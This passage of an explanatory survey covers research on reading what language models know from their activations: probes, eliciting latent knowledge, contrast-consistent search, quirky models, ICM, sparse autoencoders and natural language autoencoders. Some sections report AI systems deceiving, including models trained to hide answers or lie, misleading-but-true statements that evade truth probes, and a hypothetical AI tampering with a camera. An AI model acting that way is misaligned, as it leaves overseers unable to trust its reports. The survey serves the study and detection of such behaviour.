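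*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can also improve this kind of recall. A model that never produces a fact in 1,000 short answers may therefore still be able to recall it when elicited differently. The reasoning experiments used different models from the 2025 study, so it is unclear how much of the 9 percent their methods would recover.

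### What the probe might be detecting

Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe on questions that the model answered correctly by default. They used those default answers as the correct examples and sampled the wrong ones at a high temperature, which makes improbable tokens more common. The labels therefore correlated with the probability the model assigned to each answer, so the probe might have learned to detect probability instead of truth. If it had learned only that, it would have ranked candidate answers roughly by probability and would not have favored answers that the model never produced.

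The probe can't have succeeded by detecting easy questions either, because K compares answers to the same question. Question difficulty does explain much of the success of probes that predict whether a model will answer correctly. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) found that predictions from a different model's activations on the same question were usually about as accurate as those from the model's own. A model's own activations had a consistent advantage, of about 5 percent, only on factual questions where one model was right and the other wrong, and they had no advantage in mathematics.

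The probe may be responding to how plausible a name looks, which is harder to rule out. "Volvo Buses" looks like the maker of the Volvo B58 even if the model has learned nothing about the B58. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) examined 12 models and found that one of two internal signals of truthfulness depends on the answer itself rather than on the question.

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) measured how plausibility affects probes that separate valid from invalid conclusions in logic problems. It reports the AUC, the chance that a random valid conclusion scores higher than a random invalid one. A probe on the smallest model scored 0.962 with the premises and still scored 0.817 without them, so much of the signal came from the conclusion alone. But when the invalid conclusion used the same words with the roles exchanged, the probe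 scored 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them. Probing the factual answers of Gekhman and colleagues without their questions would show how much of the 40 percent is due to plausibility.

### A stronger baseline from the outputs

By definition, hidden knowledge requires an internal function to outperform every external one, but Gekhman and colleagues tested only three external functions. A better one could shrink or close the gap, as the logic experiments illustrate. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, answered "yes" to all 1,200 problems, half of which had invalid conclusions. Its answers therefore did not distinguish valid conclusions from invalid ones, although the probe's AUC was 0.964.

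But Villuri and colleagues also looked at the scores the model gives "yes" and "no" before it answers. The "yes" score was always higher, though by a larger margin when the conclusion was valid. That margin alone distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.887. Requiring a larger margin before counting an answer as "yes" raised accuracy from 50 to 81 percent, and four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect. Most of the apparently hidden knowledge was already in the output probabilities.

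When models wrote their own conclusions, ten simple features of the text, including its length and whether it was complete, predicted correctness without using probabilities. For a model with 4 billion parameters, these features predicted it better than a probe did (an AUC of 0.947 against 0.818), because the models often failed by writing fragments.

The same correction wouldn't remove the gap that Gekhman and colleagues found, because their K depends only on the order of the candidates, and moving a threshold doesn't change that order. A threshold problem can make a model's answers look much worse than its ranking, but it can't make the self-check rank candidates worse than the probe does. To close the gap, an external function would have to rank the candidates better, perhaps by letting the model reason before it checks each one.

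Internal access has a clearer advantage when a model conceals what it knows. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, gave eight models questions with four candidate answers and used their activations to identify the answer each model recognised. Accuracy was 70 to 87 percent on known facts and 28 to 40 percent on unknown ones, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Recognition stayed high when researchers prompted or trained the models to hide their answers, but dropped to the level of unknown facts after training that removed the knowledge. A tester who saw only the answers could easily confuse hidden knowledge with removed knowledge. But deliberate concealment seems to be uncommon without such prompting or training. *Cognitive Dissonance* (2023) attributed most disagreements between probes and outputs in the models of its time to different prediction pathways, and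 only a few to deception.

### Whether better models hide more

If better models had more unstated knowledge, a capability gain would be a reason to search their activations. Gekhman and colleagues can't say whether they do, because the resources required limited their experiment to models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In the logic experiments, the probe's advantage over the yes–no margin fell from 0.076 at 0.6 billion parameters to 0.010 at 4 billion and 0.008 at 8 billion. On TruthfulQA, Park and colleagues found that the gap between the probe's accuracy and the model's own was roughly 23 points for Qwen3-4B and 9.6 for Qwen3-32B. The smaller model's probe was only about 10 points less accurate than the larger one's, so most of the larger model's improvement came from expressing what a probe could already read in the smaller one. Reasoning also helped the weaker models most in the 2026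 experiments on recall, which Gekhman and colleagues take as a sign that those models have more hidden knowledge.

The results on Wikipedia facts complicate this trend. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that a model had not encoded fell from 85 percent with 1 billion parameters to 23 percent with 27 billion. In the smallest model, then, at most 15 percent of the facts could have been encoded but out of reach. As the models grew, that share rose to a peak of 40 percent without reasoning and 33 percent with it. For GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro with reasoning, it was 11 to 12 percent. Storing more facts can thus increase the number that a model fails to state, while better recall reduces it. A higher score on a test of facts doesn't show which of these happened, and if recall improved, the gain consists of knowledge that is no longer hidden.

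People already knew all the facts in these experiments. The researchers needed the answers to train the probes, mark the samples and supply the candidates that the models never produced. For a question that nobody can answer, someone would have to propose the candidates and rely on a probe trained on other questions. Orgad and colleagues found that probes trained on one task rarely beat output probabilities at detecting errors on another, unless the tasks required similar skills. A scientist might still use a probe's ranking to decide which hypothesis to test first, but would have to come up with the hypotheses and run the test.

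## Finding what a model takes to be true without labels

Researchers can look up the answers they need to train a probe on questions such as which company makes a bus. But if a model knows more than the people supervising it, their labels will be missing or wrong on the questions where its knowledge would be most useful. Wrong labels can do more harm than missing ones, because a probe trained on them may learn to predict what people believe.

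In 2020 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, called the information at stake *inaccessible*. According to the Alignment Newsletter's summary of his definition, information is accessible if people can check it directly, or if a model trained on something they can check would also provide it. For example, a model trained to predict what happens in a day might also predict what happens in a month. Another person's thoughts meet neither condition, even if a model predicts that person's words very well. *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* describes a hypothetical world with machine learning but no Newtonian mechanics, where a network learns to predict the positions of the planets. People there could check every predicted position, but they couldn't fine-tune the network on true forces, as Vafa and colleagues did, because nobody would know the forces.

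### The diamond in the vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) present the problem through a thought experiment in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault. Its central part, the *predictor*, receives the camera footage so far and a possible plan, and predicts what the camera will show if the system carries out the plan. The system searches for plans whose predicted footage people would approve of. Many plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, so the footage would still show a diamond on its pedestal. But the predictor could hardly forecast footage from a tampered camera without representing the tampering in some way, so the information people need is somewhere in its activations.

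The obvious remedy is to train a *reporter*, an additional part that reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can supply correct answers only for situations they understand. They would train the reporter on those and hope that it also answers correctly elsewhere. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that could result:

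- The *direct translator* converts the predictor's representation of the situation into human terms. If the predictor represents what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond and checks whether that point lies inside the vault.
- The *human simulator* takes only the plan and the footage, and works out what a person who saw them would believe.

| Situation | Direct translator | Human simulator |
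|---|---|---|
| Diamond on the pedestal, camera working | yes | yes |
| Diamond stolen in full view | no | no |
| Diamond stolen, camera tampered with undetectably | no | yes |

People can label the intact vault and the open theft. Both reporters answer correctly on these cases, so they have the same training loss. If people mislabel some cases, training favors the human simulator, because it reproduces their mistakes.

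Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that translation is the most natural way for a reporter to answer, and they don't claim that training would produce the human simulator. But they want a training method that works in the worst case, and they can describe a case in which the training fails. Their description treats the predictor as an orderly network of probabilities. No real model is that orderly, but they doubt that a messier predictor would make honest reporting easier. Experiments are needed to find out how likely the failure is, because that depends on how real networks generalise.

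### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed to do without labels. Their method, *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), relies on a logical property of truth: a statement and its negation can't both be true. It works as follows:

1. Turn each yes–no question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
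2. Run the model on both texts and record the activations h⁺ (for "yes") and h⁻ (for "no").
3. Normalise the activations by subtracting the average of all the h⁺ from each h⁺, and the average of all the h⁻ from each h⁻. Without this step, the most obvious difference within a pair would be the final word.
4. Train a linear probe that turns h⁺ into a probability p⁺ and h⁻ into a probability p⁻. Choose its weights to minimise the average over all pairs of

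 [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]².

5. Answer each question with the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, counting anything above 0.5 as a yes.

The first term of the formula is the *consistency loss*, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, so Burns and colleagues added the *confidence loss*, which is zero only if one of the probabilities is zero. With p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the consistency loss is 0.01 and the confidence loss is 0.04, for a total of 0.05. A probe that outputs 0.5 for both has a loss of 0.25.

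A perfectly confident probe that gets every answer backwards also has zero loss, so the method doesn't determine which side means "true". Burns and colleagues used whichever reading was more accurate on the test questions, so this step still relied on labels, though it used only one bit from each test's answer key.

They tried CCS on ten sets of questions, covering topics from film reviews to common sense. Averaged over five models, it was right 71.2 percent of the time, compared with 67.2 percent when they asked the models directly and corrected for any preference for one answer. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7 percent. (They left a sixth model out of the averages because it had already trained on most of the questions.)

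The most suggestive result came from a prompt that began with several wrongly answered questions. It reduced the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. It looks like the model represented some correct answers that it didn't output. However, correct answers at the start of the prompt had a similar effect, so Burns and colleagues suspect that the prompt may have lowered accuracy simply because it was unfamiliar.

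They also tested a simpler method, which finds the direction along which the differences between paired activations vary most (the first *principal component*). It was right 70.1 percent of the time. The consistency requirement in CCS added about one point, so most of CCS's success came from comparing paired texts.

### Consistent features that are not the truth

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that the requirement does not single out truth. For any rule g that assigns 1 or 0 to each question, such as 1 if the question has an even number of letters and 0 otherwise, a probe can set p⁺ = g and p⁻ = 1 − g. Its consistency loss is [g − (1 − (1 − g))]² = 0. Its confidence loss is also zero, because one of the two probabilities is zero for every question. The probe therefore has the lowest possible loss, although it answers every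 question according to g.

The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training would find them or that they could be linear. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments to see what training finds. They gave Chinchilla, a language model, film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The unsupervised methods' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance. The principal-component method and many of the CCS probes instead sorted the prompts by the added word, some of the probes with 100 percent accuracy.

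A more realistic prompt introduced Alice, an expert whose judgments everyone copies, and stated her opinion of each review. The researchers had chosen these opinions at random. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive. In another experiment, the prompt never stated her opinion of the text being classified. It only showed that Alice, who dislikes capitalism, always gives the wrong topic for texts about companies. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes predicted Alice's answer, although the probes differed only in their random starting weights. The other unsupervised methods mostly predicted the right topic.

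These probes behaved much like a human simulator, though Farquhar and colleagues note that the film review probe might only have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matched the one at the end of the prompt. Probes trained with labels did well in all these experiments, so the activations still contained the right answer, but nothing in the unsupervised methods favored it over other prominent features.

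Farquhar and colleagues doubt that a stricter consistency test would fix this, because a good language model can also represent what other people believe, and those beliefs are roughly consistent too. Burns had argued in 2022 that a model would have only a few such features, so someone could list them and pick out the model's own beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues expect many, since representing superstitions and the beliefs of political groups and famous people helps a model predict internet text. The proof shows that negation consistency is not enough, but these experiments don't measure how many such features a real model has.

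*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tried to repair the method by grouping similar pairs and normalising each group separately, which should remove distractions such as Alice's opinion. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) raised a broader problem in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. According to their summary, *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, they used LLaMA 30B to test CCS and a probe that Azaria and Mitchell had trained with labels. Both failed to generalise "in very basic ways". The labelled probe did poorly on negated versions of the kinds of statements it had learned to classify, and CCS sometimes found features unrelated to truth. Even training with labels doesn't guarantee that a probe has learned truth if a simpler pattern also fits the labels.

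### Models trained to err on cue

To test whether a probe recovers what a model knows when its answers are wrong, researchers need a model that demonstrably has the right answer. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, made 96 such models from eight base models and twelve sets of questions. They fine-tuned each one to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to make a particular mistake when the name Bob appeared. On addition problems with Bob in the prompt, the model accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, such as 25 + 30 = 65.

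The researchers trained probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. In Alice's prompts, the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so a probe could learn to detect either. This is the same kind of ambiguity as with the two reporters, but here the researchers could see which way the probes generalised. They scored a probe by

share recovered = (AUC of the probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor),

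where the ceiling is the AUC of a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts, and the floor that of a probe trained on Bob's wrong labels in Bob's prompts.

The best method, a probe trained with labels on paired activations like those CCS uses, recovered 89 percent of the gap. Mallen and colleagues then ran a harder test, training only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and testing on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The share recovered fell to 75 percent, with an AUC of 0.79 between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87. This share tended to be higher for more capable base models.

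Probes on middle layers usually tracked the correct answer, but probes on later layers sometimes tracked Bob's answer. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer that was nearly as informative as the best one. They chose it using only the training questions, so the rule would also work on questions whose answers nobody can check.

CCS recovered 54 percent when it trained on Alice's easy questions. The share fell to 15 percent when it trained on all the questions, including the hard ones and Bob's, although CCS needs no labels and so should have benefited from the extra questions. The principal-component method fell from 54 to 36 percent. When the wording of the questions varied, CCS recovered nothing on the model Mistral 7B, while the best labelled probe still recovered 83 percent.

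Another approach detects when a model's answers deserve distrust but doesn't try to correct them. Mallen and colleagues recorded the typical pattern of probe outputs across all layers for Alice's easy questions, then measured how far the outputs for each new question departed from it. This separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUC of about 0.95, without using any examples of wrong answers. A supervisor would know which answers to examine but would still need another way to find the right ones.

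These results are good evidence that a model can represent a correct answer while giving a wrong one, and that a probe trained on easy cases can often read it. But the conditions were favorable. Each model still had to answer Alice's questions correctly, so training encouraged it to preserve the correct answer. A model rewarded for the same mistake in every context might not preserve it. The hard questions were also of the same kind as the easy ones, such as sums with larger numbers.

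### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, found a much more successful way to work without labels, and it does not involve reading activations. *Internal coherence maximization* (ICM) has a base model label a whole set of examples so that the labels fit together. It looks for the labels that maximise

U = α × Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled examples) − number of contradictions,

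where xᵢ is an example, yᵢ its label and α a constant. The sum measures *mutual predictability*, meaning how well the model can predict each label from the others. If the examples are solutions to mathematics problems and the labels mark the correct ones, a model that understands mathematics can infer the pattern and predict the rest. The model could also predict the labels easily if they were all "true", so ICM subtracts a penalty for contradictions, such as two different answers to the same problem that both count as true.

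Trying every combination of labels is impossible, so ICM searches step by step. It usually starts with eight random labels. It then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label the model rates most likely, resolves any contradictions and recalculates U. It keeps changes that raise U and occasionally accepts one that lowers it, mostly early in the search. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the labels or put the labeled examples in its prompt.

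The accuracy of the resulting models, in percent, was close to that of models trained on labels from outside:

| Task | Outside labels | ICM | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school mathematics | 78.1 | 77.0 | 67.0 |
| Recognising common misconceptions | 92.0 | 90.9 | 63.0 |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 65.5 | 68.0 | 53.0 |
| Telling which of two blog posts a man wrote | 80.5 | 79.7 | not tested |

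In the reply-choosing task, the outside labels came from individual crowd workers, and ICM outperformed them. The blog-post task is the closest of the four to a question humans can't answer, since five people who tried it were right only about 60 percent of the time. The researchers could check the model's answers because the bloggers had stated their gender. Wen and colleagues also used ICM to help train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it scored as well as one trained with professional human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code.

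Much of this success probably comes from showing the model what the task is. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, put a few examples with random labels into the prompt. This alone closed 53 to 93 percent of the performance gap between asking the model directly and giving it many correctly labelled examples. They then fed the model's predictions back to it as examples and removed contradictions, which closed 83 to 100 percent of the gap. In their version of the blog post test, the model was already right about 75 percent of the time, so little ability remained hidden.

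Shrivastava and colleagues also found problems with the original experiments. In the test of misconceptions, the rule against contradictions used the answer key to decide which answers had to receive the same label. If the model recognised one answer as false, the rule could force it to label others correctly. When they ran ICM on the task of choosing replies, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75 percent and then fell to 46, and someone without an answer key wouldn't have known when to stop. Increasing the training data from about 2,000 to 30,000 examples raised accuracy by about 10 points with correct labels, but not with most of the unsupervised methods they tried. They think the larger runs teach the model something new, which no method of elicitation can do.

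ICM can also find only a pattern that the model already associates with the task. When Wen and colleagues tested it on an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun, the model did no better than chance at judging which of two poems was better. According to *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), methods of this kind succeed when the probabilities a model learned in pretraining match the data well. This is a serious limitation for scientific discovery. If experts share a mistaken theory, the labels it implies will be consistent, and a model trained on their papers will easily predict them from one another.

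### Tests with stronger distractions

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested such methods on data messier than the usual benchmarks and found that none worked reliably. The methods included prompting, CCS, the principal-component method and *easy-to-hard* probes, which learn from labelled easy examples.

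When a character in the prompt agreed at random with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 points. Extra punctuation lowered accuracy by less than 5 points for most methods, and a change of tense by less than 2, so the drop seems to depend on how prominent the distraction is to the model. The researchers also asked the model which statements rated by a fact-checking website were factually correct. The predictions of nearly all the methods matched the statements' political leaning better than their factual correctness.

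Another test mixed solutions to mathematics problems with political value judgments, which have no agreed answer. The methods' predictions were about as confident for the value judgments as for the mathematics. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) addresses a related weakness with a probe that has more than two classes, so it can classify a statement as neither true nor false. Canavan and colleagues also tried combining many probes, and combining CCS with easy labelled examples. Both helped in some tests but not in others, and a variant of the cluster-norm repair did not change their conclusions.

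Truth probes can also fail when a model is trying to mislead. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, showed that some models can reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false, so a probe has no false statement to detect. *Did you lie?* tested lie detectors on 13 reasoning models that researchers had trained to lie and whose written reasoning showed that they did not believe what they said. Every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse on them than on models prompted to lie. The quirky models had also learned their errors in training, yet probes recovered most of the correct answers. It may have helped that those models still answered truthfully for Alice, but the experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

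### Whether easy questions can replace labels

Easy-to-hard transfer has sometimes worked well. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained on simple statements can carry over to harder multiple-choice questions. In one of their tests, Canavan and colleagues trained a probe only on statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to tell malicious computer commands from safe ones. On Llama 3.1 70B, it reached an AUC of 0.87. Methods that learned from unlabelled commands did not exceed 0.75 when at least 99 percent of those commands were safe, as most would be in practice. But on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the same kind of probe reached only 0.67.

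Transfer is therefore more promising than consistency alone, particularly with more capable models, but it can't fully replace labels on questions people can't answer. In all these experiments, the researchers knew the answers to the "hard" questions. A direct translator and a human simulator would both pass such a test as long as people are right about the answers, since the two would differ only where people are wrong. Without known answers, nobody could detect that a probe's AUC was 0.67 instead of 0.87. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures may go unnoticed until they cause serious harm.

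Mallen and colleagues point out that a probe can still be useful without being more accurate than other sources, if its errors are independent of theirs. Suppose an expert and a probe each answer 80 percent of a set of yes–no questions correctly, and their errors are independent. They will both be right on 64 percent of the questions and both wrong on 4 percent, so when they agree, they are right about 94 percent of the time. But if the probe has learned to predict what experts believe, it makes the same errors they do, and its agreement is no extra evidence that an answer is right.

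In science, an experiment can often settle a few of the hard questions. A biologist with 10,000 predictions that nobody can judge might test 50 in the laboratory to see how often the probe was right. Those 50 results are labels. Training a probe on easy questions may greatly reduce the number of labels needed, but someone has to choose the questions first, and they must be about concepts that people already have, such as the concept of a diamond.

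## Finding concepts nobody labelled, and tests with planted secrets

Probes can detect only concepts that somebody has already labelled. Two other methods start from the activations and describe whatever is in them. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) use a learned dictionary, and natural language autoencoders (NLAs) write sentences. Both produce plausible-looking descriptions that need checking, so researchers have trained secrets into models and counted how often each method finds them.

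### More concepts than dimensions

Each layer of a transformer reads a running list of numbers for every token, called the *residual stream*, and adds its own results to it. Language models seem to distinguish far more concepts than this list has numbers, even when it has 4,096 of them. According to the *superposition hypothesis*, they do this by giving each concept a direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap slightly. If so, a researcher can't identify the concepts by reading the numbers one by one.

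A space with 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions that are exactly perpendicular, but for vastly more that are nearly so. Two directions picked at random typically have a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, where 0 means perpendicular. These small overlaps cause errors when the network reads out a concept. If k other concepts are active at strength 1, the error is roughly

√(k / 4096).

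With 100 active concepts, the error is 0.16, so the network can still distinguish a present concept (1) from an absent one (0). With 4,096 active concepts, the error is as large as the signal. Superposition therefore works only if few concepts are active at a time. This is plausible for text, where unrelated concepts such as suspension bridges and division by zero rarely appear in the same sentence.

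### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

An SAE uses this sparsity to search for the directions. Given an activation h, it first computes how strongly each feature is present:

aᵢ = max(0, eᵢ·h + bᵢ).

This step is the *encoder*. The *decoder* then adds the features' directions dᵢ, in those proportions, to a constant c, which gives the approximation ĥ. Training adjusts c and all the e's, b's and d's to minimise the average of

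|h − ĥ|² + λ(a₁|d₁| + a₂|d₂| + …).

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction and the second penalises every use of a feature. The second term includes |dᵢ|, the length of the direction, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making the a's tiny and the d's huge.

Most features end up at zero because a feature turns on only when it reduces the error by more than the penalty for using it. Suppose a feature's direction has length 1 and the other features leave an amount r in that direction unexplained. Using the feature at strength a then adds (r − a)² + λa to the loss, which is lowest at a = r − λ/2. If r is smaller than λ/2, the feature stays off. The constant λ therefore sets how much a concept must contribute before the SAE represents it, and a real but faint concept can fall below that threshold.

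Bricken, Templeton and colleagues applied the method to a one-layer language model in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). They split 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including one for DNA sequences and one for Hebrew text. A rater who did not know which were which found the features much easier to interpret than the neurons.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) did the same for Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and these accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations.

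The features come without names, so researchers name each one by reading the passages in which it is most active. They then test the name by checking whether the concept is present whenever the feature is active, and whether changing the feature changes the model's output in a way that fits the name.

One feature was most active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. Claude 3 Opus rated how well about 1,000 of its activations matched the bridge, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). Strong activations matched well, while weaker ones also occurred on related landmarks. The feature responded to the bridge in several languages and in pictures, even though the SAE was trained only on text. When Templeton and colleagues fixed the feature at ten times its usual maximum, the model described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

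Another feature took more work to identify. The researchers started with the feature and had to work out which concept it represented. It was active on the misspelled variable "rihgt" in a Python program and on similar bugs in two other programming languages, but not on the same misspelling in English prose. It was also active on division by zero, so the researchers settled on "errors in code" rather than the narrower "typos in code". When they forced the feature on, the model produced a false error message for a correct program. When they forced it to a large negative value, the model predicted the output that a faulty program would have produced without the bug.

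The researchers still had to recognise the concept, and mistakes in naming it can be hard to detect. It is easier to check whether the passages that activate a feature fit its name than whether the feature responds to every passage that fits. Templeton and colleagues point out that many features may represent something narrower than their names suggest.

Rare concepts are also hard to find, because the less often a concept occurs, the larger the dictionary has to be before it includes a feature for that concept. But of the 34 million features in the largest dictionary, 65 percent never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which leaves roughly 12 million working features. In the smallest dictionary, about 2 percent were inactive. Even a very large dictionary may not contain an unknown concept that the model uses only occasionally.

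### Features in random networks

Probes, SAEs and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares this problem to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain that predicted the emotional content of the photographs. It had tested a great many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some matched by chance.

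One possible reason is that text already consists of many rare patterns, which a random network passes on in its activations. An SAE can then find a feature for a particular word even though the network has learned nothing about that word. This is a serious objection to counting interpretable features as evidence of what a model knows, but it applies to some features more than others. Claude 3 Sonnet had a feature for addition, which was active on a function that adds two numbers and also on a function that calls the first one. Forcing this feature on made the model predict that a program multiplying 1 by 2 would output 3, which a random network could hardly do. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test every finding against explicit alternatives, and a random network is an obvious one to include.

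Dictionaries also vary from one training run to the next. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. For SAEs with 131,000 features on one part of Llama 3 8B, only about 30 percent of the features were shared across runs. The others may still describe real patterns, since there can be several good ways to divide up the same activations. But this variation means that a dictionary isn't an inventory of the model's own concepts, and that a concept missing from one dictionary may appear in another.

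These weaknesses may help explain why SAEs usually performed worse in the 2025 comparisons than ordinary probes at detecting labelled concepts and than simple baselines at steering.

### The dispute over readable neurons

Cammarata argued in October 2026 that a network's own neurons are readable, and that researchers, Cammarata included, had misread the evidence for superposition. If the neurons are readable, researchers can study them directly, without a second network to produce a dictionary.

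The best-known example was a neuron in the image network InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and so seemed to combine two unrelated concepts. *推翻一切！* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet Leiphone, reports that Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects V shapes. It also responds to the pointed faces of foxes and to jets of flame, and round objects push its activation the other way. Cammarata attributes such apparent mixing of concepts to weak tools and flaws in the network's design. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had been easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 percent were after later improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data.

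When a neuron still seems to detect several unrelated things, Cammarata usually finds a chain of related ones connecting them. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself". Without the middle step, the first and last would look unrelated. Leiphone describes an experiment in which Cammarata shrank a layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained it. Superposition predicts that unrelated concepts would then have to share neurons. Instead, each neuron covered a broader family of similar shapes, such as curves at many angles. Cammarata also found that SAE features responded to a broader range of inputs than the original neurons did.

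Templeton and colleagues found the opposite in Claude 3 Sonnet, where 100 randomly chosen features were significantly easier to interpret than 100 randomly chosen neurons. The models and tools differed, so neither result refutes the other. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linda Linsefors (2026) suggests a way to reconcile some of the evidence. A transformer's neurons sit in separate blocks, called MLPs, that read from and write to the residual stream. Linsefors expects superposition in the stream, where compression is needed more, but not in the neurons, where interference would cause too much noise. The SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet decomposed the stream, so their success is compatible with readable neurons. *Towards Monosemanticity* did decompose neurons, but in a very small model.

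*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper to Cammarata's essay, tested the claim on the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The model is a *mixture-of-experts*, which sends each token to only a few of its many blocks of neurons. When the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of the neurons in the chosen blocks, the loss rose by only 2.9 percent. AI agents then wrote descriptions of individual neurons, and another model used them to predict whether a neuron would be active in a given passage. It was right 95 percent of the time, but the test was easy because the passages without activity were random text. A model could also use the descriptions to write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is a harder test because a vague description would not be enough.

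The sparsity result came from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss within the same 2.9 percent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. In the model that Tigges and colleagues used, their own rule kept about 18 percent of neurons once the count included a block that processes every token. So even if each neuron is readable, fully explaining how a large model handles one token might involve reading hundreds of thousands of them.

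Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied both what activates neurons and what neurons contribute to the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B promotes the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of what activates this neuron does not mention John. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

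The evidence supports Cammarata's view that most neurons have describable functions, at least in the models examined so far. There is weaker evidence that someone could identify a model's knowledge from those descriptions. The forum writer testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praises the work but notes that the field originally also aimed to anticipate behaviour nobody had yet observed. A description based on known texts can predict a neuron's activity on similar texts and still be wrong about a new situation.

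### Natural language autoencoders

An SAE feature or a neuron has to wait for someone to name it. NLAs, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, produce a description in words directly. The main paper is *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). An NLA consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

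1. The *verbaliser* receives a single activation h in its prompt, in the place of a word, and writes a description z of at most about 500 tokens.
2. The *reconstructor* receives only z and outputs an estimate h′ of the original activation.

If h′ is close to h, the description must have carried much of what was in the activation. The verbaliser's reward is therefore

−|h − h′|².

Reinforcement learning trains the verbaliser on this reward, while the reconstructor learns to turn the descriptions back into activations. The share of variance explained is

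1 − (average of |h − h′|²) / (average of |h − h̄|²),

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the description and always output the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

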